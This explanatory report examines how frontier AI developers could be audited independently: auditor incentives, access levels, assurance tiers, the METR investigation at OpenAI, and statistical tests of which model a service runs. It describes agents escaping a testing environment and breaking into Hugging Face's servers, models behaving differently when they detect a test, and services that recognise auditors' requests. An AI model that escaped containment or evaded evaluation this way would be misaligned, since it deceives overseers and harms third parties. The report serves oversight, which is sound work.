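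Friendships and careers belong there as well. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation ended. Ties like this would be a serious matter under a financial auditor's rules, although a small field will have many of them and they prove nothing about the investigation.

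### Assignment and pooled fees

A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer at random. This can work with as few as two auditors, because each would have the same chance of getting the next audit whatever it reported. Choosing again every year would waste effort, because an auditor may need months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning the client's business takes a lot of work.

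The main difficulty is matching auditors to tasks. A firm that understands biological weapons may know little about computer security, so the regulator would have to hold a separate draw for each kind of risk, and some lists might have only one name. Developers would also worry about showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they did not choose. They could have a right to object for stated reasons, such as the auditor's ties to a competitor, but not to pick the replacement. The regulator would need enough expertise to keep incompetent firms off its lists.

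Assigning auditors to companies does not settle who pays them. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading companies each put about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They calculated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. The fund would grow with the industry, and no assessor would lose its income by offending one company.

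But if contributions are voluntary, the companies could all stop paying when the fund's assessors become too strict for them. A compulsory levy would prevent this, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small one could support a substantial expansion of auditing. However, they don't recommend any payment model, because there is little evidence beyond Gujarat. A fund would also achieve little if companies picked their own auditors, since they could still shop for lenient ones.

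Charitable donations already pay for part of the evaluators' work, but they can also create conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that charities and a steady exchange of staff tie these organisations closely to the AI industry. In the sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) adds that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator that takes nothing from a developer may still depend on someone who profits when the developer does well. A levy avoids this problem because nobody can withdraw it over a particular finding.

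### Insurers as the auditor's client

An insurer that covers a developer's liability loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a good reason to hire a strict auditor. It can also encourage developers to get audited by charging lower premiums to those that pass. That would be useful because demand for independent assurance is lower than its value would justify, according to the non-profit Partnership on AI.

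However, an insurer has no direct financial stake in losses above the policy limit. If a hypothetical policy pays out at most $500 million and an accident causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 1% of the loss. It would have little reason to pay for an audit of the risks that frontier AI laws mainly address. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurers will find AI risks harder to handle than car accidents, because the damage could be worldwide, and that strong liability laws would have to come first. Some insurers would rather exclude AI from their policies. Insurer-paid audits better suit frequent harms of limited size, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, because an insurer can learn from claims whether its auditors were right.

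### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation forces a company to change its auditor after a set number of years. Listed companies in Britain already have to do this for their accounts, and Koivula and Tlaie want the same for AI assessors. Rotation reduces the future fees that an auditor can protect by writing a lenient report. If the auditor in the earlier example had only one year and $1 million of fees left, the sanction needed to deter it would fall from just over $50 million to just over $10 million. The auditor also knows that a successor will soon read its files.

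Mandatory rotation may not prevent false reports. In Gujarat, auditors had to leave a plant after three years, and almost a third of their readings were still false. A departing auditor could take its reputation for leniency to the next plant. With six large developers and a handful of auditors, the auditors could easily end up swapping clients. Each change would also lose some of the outgoing auditor's knowledge of the developer's systems. Rotation probably works best when someone other than the developer chooses the next auditor, but then most of the benefit comes from how the auditor is assigned.

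An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has something to gain from a friendly report, even if the evaluator's employer does not. Cooling-off periods address this conflict of interest, and Brundage and colleagues recommend them for moves in both directions between auditors and developers. AEF-1 is weaker because, according to Bak-Coleman, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could negotiate a much higher salary with a company while assessing it.

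A waiting period removes people from a tiny workforce. Some of those best able to assess a frontier developer have just left one, and a two-year ban would cover several generations of models. A reasonable compromise would be to let former employees of a developer assess its competitors immediately, subject to confidentiality rules, but make them wait before assessing the developer itself. A ban on evaluators discussing jobs with a developer during an assessment and for some months afterwards would shrink the workforce much less, because they could keep working as evaluators.

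### Licensed verifiers or government inspectors

Several proposals would license private firms, often called independent verification organisations, to certify AI systems. The Center for Democracy & Technology lists this among the main designs under discussion, along with a single testing body and a government office that approves systems before release. Private firms can specialise, and the regulator can penalise a firm by revoking its licence.

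Licensing is less reliable if developers choose among the licensed firms. Chile's stations also needed the government's permission to operate and could lose it, yet they became more lenient as soon as drivers had an alternative. Competition works better where buyers want rigour. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. An AI company that sells to hospitals or banks might likewise pay extra for a certificate its customers respect, but a company that wants only to satisfy the law will look for the one that is easiest to get. Licensing would be safer if the regulator assigned the firms, or if firms competed to be the only verifier of a particular risk for a fixed term. A sole verifier might become slow or expensive, though service at Chile's monopoly stations was about as good as at competing ones, apart from longer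 inspections.

Government inspectors do not need to win clients. In research from the 1990s that Barahona and colleagues cite, California state officials failed cars more than twice as often as private stations did. This fits the pattern in Chile, though it doesn't prove that every extra failure was correct. A developer also can't dismiss government inspectors, who can have legal powers that no contractor has.

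Public inspection has failed as well. Gujarat's High Court set up private audits in 1996 because people thought the regulator's own inspections were not working, and the regulator has about 20,000 plants to watch. AI has few enough companies that a government with the staff could inspect them. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has far less. Inspectors also depend on the government of the day. A White House official said of the companies, "These people are not 12-year-olds," and told Curi that they have the most expertise.

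The two approaches can be combined. The European think tank interface wants public money to help build a market of private assessors and more evaluation capacity inside governments. The work could be divided as it was in Gujarat, where the colleges that did the back-checks were not allowed to audit those plants themselves, so they had no clients there to protect. A government team too small to audit every developer could recheck a random sample of the private auditors' findings, which would require far fewer experts than doing all the audits itself.

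### Evaluators inside the company

The companies currently favour placing outside evaluators in their offices. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outsiders continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

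Evaluators who stay inside a company can see what a visitor would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the finished version is ready for outsiders to test. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. A permanent team can also use what it learns about how the company works in many assessments.

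The drawback is that evaluators grow close to the company's staff. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who have a desk and go to the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on equipment that Anthropic supplies.

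The comparison with banking is also weak because bank supervisors work for the state, so a bank cannot send them home. The same is true of the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, whom Bak-Coleman cites as another model. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The disclosure is to its credit, but it does not reduce the incentive to stay on good terms.

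The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, lists conditions that would help. Under these conditions, a company should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find. It should also let in several organisations and allow them to publish their disagreements. The condition most relevant to the inequality between companies and evaluators is protection from retaliation, including funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report.

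A developer could meet that condition without waiting for a law. It could sign a three-year contract with the evaluators, pay the whole cost into an outside fund at the start, and give up the right to end their access except for a serious security breach confirmed by an independent arbitrator. The evaluators would still have friends at the company, and they would start to worry about renewal in the third year. But for most of the contract, they would not lose income or access over a critical report.

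## What the auditor is allowed to see

Even an auditor with nothing to lose by reporting a breach can report only what they find, and the company largely decides where they may look. They may be able to send the model questions, examine its inner workings, read records about it or talk to the people who built it. The kinds of access they get determine what they can conclude.

### Six kinds of access

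A developer might make several claims about a model that could help someone build a weapon. Each kind of access lets an auditor test only some of those claims.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | The model's answers to the auditor's own inputs | The chatbot refuses these 500 dangerous requests | The model is incapable of helping with the weapon |
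| Model internals | Some or all of the model's output probabilities, written reasoning, internal activity and weights, perhaps with permission to retrain it | The model still cannot help after retraining removes its refusals | Staff tested the model before they started using it |
| Training and test records | Test questions, scores, logs of training runs, records of computing use | The published score is the one the tests produced | The company has no models missing from the records |
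| Logs of internal use | Who ran which model, when and with what permissions | Nobody used the model for ordinary work before 1 March | The tests done before 1 March were any good |
| Governance documents | Minutes, approvals, risk assessments, incident reports | A named executive approved the release | The executive understood the test results |
| Staff interviews | Answers from the people who did the work | Safety staff know how to stop a release and believe they can | The model scores below a danger threshold |

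Black-box queries leave such a large gap because a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability. An auditor can close much of the gap without looking inside the model if the developer lets them query a version with few safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model. Brundage and colleagues recommend this to find out how bad things could get if the safeguards failed.

An auditor can have full or partial access to a model's internals. White-box access gives the auditor everything, including the weights, the architecture and the training data. Gray-box access gives a partial view, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A company can therefore truthfully say it gave an auditor access to a model's internals while withholding the weights.

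The records and interviews are most useful together. Minutes might record that the safety team approved a model on 3 March, while usage logs show that 200 engineers had been working with it since 20 February. The auditor could then ask in interviews whether anyone objected. But the company produced these records, so an auditor who suspects falsification has to compare them with something harder to fake, such as how much computing the company's chips did in total.

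### Why querying the model is too little

Stephen Casper and colleagues set out the case against relying on queries in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* in 2024. One difficulty is that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of dangerous requests, the chance that n randomly chosen requests all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An auditor who sees no failures in 10,000 requests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%. If the public sent a million dangerous requests a year (an invented figure), a rate below 0.03% could still mean up to 300 harmful answers. The true number could be much higher, because attackers do not choose their requests at random.

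An auditor who has the weights can search for failures far more efficiently. They can calculate how each small change to a request alters the probability of a harmful answer, and keep the changes that raise it. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether this brings back a dangerous ability that the developer had suppressed by teaching the model to refuse. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information such as documentation, data and the developer's own test results, which helps an auditor decide where to look.

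Black-box testing is still useful because it examines the product people actually use and exposes few secrets. A single harmful answer also disproves a claim that the model always refuses harmful requests, though finding none is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

Some auditors have gained better access since 2024, but they also need more. Apollo Research notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By contrast, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies provided their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI in-house.

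More of the risk now arises before release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies deploy their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. An auditor could not learn this from the models' weights alone.

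### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the higher levels the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

To see how the levels differ, suppose a developer claims that it tests all high-risk models before its staff use them. It tested Model A on time. It tested Model B two weeks after its engineers started using it to write code. It trained Model C for a secret project and never tested it.

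An AAL-1 audit, which provides limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor queries several versions of the model, can switch off the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs, and sees the chain of thought. They also get a small amount of non-public information and interview key staff about who is responsible for what. For the rest, they rely heavily on the company's written statements.

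If the company submits Model A, the auditor can test it for dangerous abilities and check that the paperwork describes a test done before internal use. The auditor could then report finding no sign of a late test for Model A, but would learn nothing about Models B or C. A company that wanted to pass would submit A.

An **AAL-2** audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and covers company practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor gets gray-box access, samples of the training and test logs, records of computing use and of decisions, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and bases the conclusions mainly on evidence gathered first-hand.

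An auditor at this level who checked Model B could discover that it was tested late by comparing the date of its test with the date its internal use began. If the developer has 20 high-risk models on its list and the auditor picks five at random, the chance of picking B is 25%. If the developer had tested two models late, the chance of catching at least one would be about 45%. Checking all 20 would catch B but not C, which is not on the list. Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-2 audit can miss undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud.

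At AAL-3 (high assurance), the lead auditor stays for several years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine any system or decision. They can interview anyone relevant and have continuous access to internal messages about safety and security. The company no longer chooses what is in scope, so the auditor depends much less on the company's statements.

The auditor could find Model C through compute accounting, which means checking what the company's chips did for work the company hasn't explained. Suppose the chips ran for a total of 100 million hours in a year and the declared projects account for 92 million. If training a high-risk model takes at least 5 million hours, the remaining 8 million would be enough to train one, while 2 million would not. This works less well if the company made Model C by fine-tuning an existing model, which might take very little computing.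 It also fails if the company has tampered with the monitoring.

At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, the auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independently chosen teams have full access, inspect buildings at short notice, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing. They also test hardware samples for tampering and use cryptographic proofs to check the logs. They could expect to find Model C even if the company had falsified its computing records. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and think it may eventually be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China.

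When they published the scale in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level that anyone had reached or could reach. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting intellectual property and standardising methods. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that with large investments soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

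Very rough estimates put the cost of an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels at several million dollars a year. Those are small sums for a company with the $500 million in revenue that brings it under the Illinois law. A shortage of secure methods and qualified people is a more plausible reason for staying at AAL-1 than the price.

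The levels help readers see what a favourable report leaves out, but they come from precedents in other industries, and nobody knows how many more breaches an auditor would catch at AAL-2 than at AAL-1. A higher level also doesn't make up for a badly defined claim. A developer could make its claim true by classing Model B as low-risk, or by saying that engineers who used it were "testing" it, so the auditor would need to define both terms before looking at any logs.

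Real audits may not fit neatly into one level, either. An Illinois auditor, for example, might get many of the AAL-2 documents without being able to run the AAL-1 tests.

### When companies let outsiders in

Most access so far has been voluntary, and the companies' main account of it is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", as a complement to a company's own safety work. Assessors might check the company's tests, run different tests of their own, or supply expertise the company lacks. The developer engages them at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, given the risk and the assessors' qualifications.

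The Forum gives good reasons for caution. Few organisations can do this work well, repeating a full set of tests is expensive, and repeating them exactly may require infrastructure that the company can't safely share. In voluntary research, a company can reasonably decide how closely an outsider should examine its work. In an audit, that discretion would let the company choose which of its claims the auditor can disprove. The Forum's report does not cover regulatory audits, so reading it as a proposal for them would be unfair.

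It also describes a weakness of audits based only on documents. Someone who reviews a company's test methods can spot a badly designed test but can't catch mistakes that appear only when the test runs. Outsiders who repeat tests often find such mistakes.

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to assess deception and the ability to plan laboratory work, among other things. An AAL-1 auditor would have roughly this kind of access.

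An outsider who has seen something may still not be free to publish it. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing its gpt-oss models, then sent the draft to the company for a publication review. METR did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between a published OpenAI paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI had followed up one of METR's recommendations, so the edit, though small, removed evidence about whether outside advice had made a difference.

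### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate on its premises. They were trying to establish what had happened and had no rule to judge it against, so this was not an audit. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, and an auditor would face many of the same terms.

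OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July 2026, and agreed with METR on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or its plans to fix the problem. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. It spoke with nine researchers in some depth. It could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. It also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask for the data it wanted.

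The visit was planned for two days. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts (records of what individual agents wrote and did), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and by the third visit they had about 1,300. METR says the return visits substantially deepened its understanding. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it could have declined, and the report would have relied on the company's selection. An auditor working under a law would need a right to make such return visits.

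METR published its report on 26 August, and OpenAI published a separate one that METR had not seen in advance. Their agreement let METR describe the general scope and terms of the work and let OpenAI redact any other non-public information. For example, OpenAI limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100. In a redaction statement on the first page, METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

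This safeguard takes little effort, and other audits could copy it. In Illinois, the auditor could sign a sentence stating whether the developer's redactions changed what a reader would conclude, so that state officials would know when to demand the full text.

A redaction statement does not show whether an auditor was under pressure to change its wording. OpenAI also gave feedback on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. METR discloses that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. This is direct evidence that voluntary access puts pressure on evaluators.

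### The November pilot

The arrangement OpenAI announced in November gives outsiders more time. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Agreed rules limit their access, but Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for publication, discussions with employees and resolving disputes.

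NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers share Mowshowitz's view that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and does not mention the stronger pledge. The complaint about a broken promise is fair, but employee-level access would not guarantee a good audit. An ordinary employee may see only their own team's work, while an auditor may need the minutes of a meeting that few employees know about. Apollo Research's freedom to explain what it could not see may prove as valuable as more access.

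### Whether staff can speak freely

Interviews can reveal what the documents leave out, but only if staff feel safe answering. A dispute at OpenAI has made this a practical concern. On 9 October 2026, the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the week before. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

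The researchers dispute this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it can't do its work without a high degree of trust.

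Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and an evaluator's involvement doesn't make every disclosure proper. But the researchers also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. Colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

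A little fear among interviewees can greatly reduce what an auditor learns. Suppose three interviewees know that the company skipped a test, and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it. If they decide independently, the auditor has an 87.5% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, the auditor's chance falls to about 27%.

The audit contract could reduce this fear by naming the auditors, stating which subjects are in scope, and barring the company from disciplining anyone for answering an in-scope question in a private interview. If the auditor leaked the answer, the company could hold the auditor liable instead of the employee. Staff who wanted to hand over documents would still need a rule about what to remove first, and someone independent to ask when the rule was unclear. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels through which employees can report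 that the company has withheld something.

### Protecting secrets without blinding the auditor

Companies have two good reasons to limit auditors' access. A rival could save months of research by learning how a developer trains its models, and an auditor may work for several developers. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law and export controls may restrict who can see certain data.

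Testing itself can be dangerous. An auditor may ask for a model with its safeguards off, which could do real damage if it got out. After incidents during outside cybersecurity evaluations of its models, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would review its approach to third-party testing. It planned to review how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how evaluators isolate the models and protect login credentials.

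These concerns are strongest for weights and for models without safeguards, and many audits need neither. To check whether the developer tested Model B before its engineers used it, an auditor needs the dates of both events and a way to confirm them. A company's need to keep its weights secret is a poor reason to withhold those dates.

Other industries have several ways to give outsiders access to more sensitive material. Auditors can work on the company's premises, or on devices that the company supplies and monitors. In mergers, a "clean team" reads the other company's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm could likewise let a few people see an AI company's training methods and bar them from advising competitors. The company can also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything, though someone still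 has to combine the findings.

When auditors work on the company's equipment, the company might watch the tests and learn to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that protect both sides. One approach uses a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip, to run the auditor's tests on the company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

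Auditors also have to protect the confidential information they receive. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions. Outside experts advise on computer security, which METR tests and audits at least once a year. METR also warns staff against betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

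Confidentiality rules make it easier for a company to open its files, but they also prevent colleagues outside the project from checking the evaluators' work. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information, so someone who learned of a danger would have to rely on the official report to make it public. The company should therefore be able to delay publication of a security flaw while it fixes it, but not to suppress the auditor's conclusion.

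When a company and its auditor still disagree about access, Brundage and colleagues want a quick appeal to an independent mediator, so that the company can't just wait until the audit is over. If the company still refuses without a good reason, they would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. An auditor denied the usage logs for Model B would treat the refusal as evidence against the developer's claim and say so in the report.

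## Whether the system tested is the system in use

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine that had to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. When they realised they could not meet the limits with a car that would sell, they wrote software to pass the emissions test instead. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* explains that regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published driving cycle, and the software recognised the cycle. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

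The laboratories' readings were accurate, but they showed only how the cars behaved in a laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy when they measured some of the cars on the road and published the results in March 2014. Volkswagen's staff gave regulators innocent technical explanations for more than a year. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation. In a later settlement, it agreed to test its cars in use with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed the discrepancy.

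An AI audit can also accurately report how a system behaved in testing without showing how it behaves in use. The company may give the auditor a different version from the one its customers use. The service may identify the auditor's requests and handle them differently. Even if the company is honest, the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### What on-road testing achieved

The EU began work on an on-road emissions test in 2007 and made it compulsory for new car models in September 2017. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the centre's on-road measurements of 117 cars. Most of the diesels approved before the change emitted far more nitrogen oxides than their laboratory limits allowed, in some cases several grams per kilometre against a limit of 0.08 or 0.18. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the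 new rules met the on-road limits.

Those limits were looser than the laboratory ones, partly to allow for errors in the portable equipment. At first, a diesel could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. Even so, emissions fell sharply, and roadside sensors also detected the drop. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025), which draws on roadside measurements from across Europe, concludes that the change of test finally made diesel cars comply.

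It also concludes that every manufacturer's vehicles had been emitting too much, though probably few manufacturers had cheated. Valverde and Giechaskiel (2020), in *Assessment of Gaseous and Particulate Emissions of a Euro 6d-Temp Diesel Vehicle*, explain that in most cases engineers had tuned the engine for laboratory conditions and neglected other conditions. An AI developer could produce a similar gap between test results and performance in use by improving a model mainly on tasks that resemble the tests. On-road measurement exposes the gap in vehicles whether or not anyone intended it. However, the European on-road test lasts only 90 to 120 minutes and is run at temperatures between −7 °C and 35 °C, so a manufacturer could still neglect emissions in colder weather.

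Stricter limits without better measurement might have led to more cheating. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes a study by Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra, who used roadside readings from 288,350 vehicles to model when carmakers break the rules. In their model, tightening the standard by 1% raised the probability of misconduct by 1.72%, because compliance became more expensive but the chance of getting caught stayed the same. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the incentive would be similar for an AI company facing a demanding test that is easy to recognise.

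### Checking which model a service runs

Many companies sell access to AI models over the internet. A customer who pays for a named model has no direct way to see which model wrote the text they get back, and the seller can save money by running a cheaper one. An auditor who has examined a model in a developer's office has a similar problem, because they need to know whether the public service runs the same model.

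Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts. For each, they collect around ten answers from a reference copy of the model and ten from the service.
2. They compare the answers to each prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same character.
3. They calculate whether answers from the same source resemble one another more than answers from different sources do.
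4. They shuffle the answers between the two piles many times and repeat the calculation, which shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.
5. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, they flag the service.

Suppose two answers from the reference copy match at 30% of positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 30%, and an answer from each matches at only 20% (invented figures). The test statistic is

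0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.20.

If both sets of answers came from the same model, it would be close to zero.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's own weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference does not prove the seller swapped the model, since compressing the weights to save memory or getting a setting wrong also changes the answers. One of the three researchers had co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The team disclosed this and says it shared no results with any of the companies before publication.

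The test works much worse when a seller swaps only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that it did no better than chance when a compressed model wrote only 20% of them. Honest sellers also make testing harder, because they run the same model with different settings. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to various services with the randomness turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model.

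The newest test deals with both problems by examining answers one at a time. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start by calculating how surprising each answer is, meaning how improbable its words are under the claimed model. They compare this with the surprise that the model's own answers would typically show:

score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

If the expected surprise is 60 with a standard deviation of 10, an answer with a surprise of 95 scores 3.5. The auditor adjusts for the seller's settings by finding the level of randomness at which the batch's scores centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of an unusual but honest setting, which shifts all the answers together, but an answer from another model tends to remain an outlier. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with what the real model produces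 under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. In one set of tests, more than seven outliers in 200 answers was enough to flag the service.

Mei and colleagues tried this test on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. They also built mixtures in which a substitute wrote some of the answers. When it wrote 10% of them, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

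When a substitute model produced 5% of the answers, the test's chance of detecting it ranged from zero to 96%, depending mostly on which model was substituted. Models from other families were the easiest to catch. The hardest was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings. The test missed that release at least 93% of the time, even when it produced a quarter of the answers. This seriously limits the test's use in auditing a developer, where the most likely mix-up is between two neighbouring versions of one model.

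Another limitation is that API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, which frontier developers rarely release. Gao and colleagues' test needs only sample answers, so an auditor could save a few hundred while examining a model on the developer's premises and later compare them with answers from the public service. Without the developer's help, outsiders can try fingerprinting, which means identifying a model by its distinctive phrasing.

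In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fingerprinted 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers and found that 11 did not match the model advertised. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers, a difference that could be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is running, but not proof. These resellers operate without the developers' permission, so they are a poor guide to how often official services mislead customers.

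### How many unannounced requests are enough

Suppose a company gives 5% of requests to a different system from the one the auditor examined. If the auditor sends 60 random, unannounced requests, the chance that all of them go to the examined system is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

The auditor would miss the other system only about 4.6% of the time. If that system handled 1% of requests, the auditor would need about 300 requests to detect it with similar confidence, which is still a small test.

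However, this calculation assumes that the auditor can tell from a single answer which system wrote it, and the results for API-TAIL show that this is often untrue. If the auditor recognises only one in five of the other system's answers, each request has a 1% chance of revealing that system instead of 5%, and an auditor who sends 60 requests will miss it about 55% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the service can't recognise the auditor's requests. If it recognises half of them and sends those to the examined system, only 30 requests can reach the other system, and the auditor misses it 21% of the time. If it recognises them all, sending more won't help, just as more laboratory tests would not have exposed Volkswagen's cars, which could recognise those tests.

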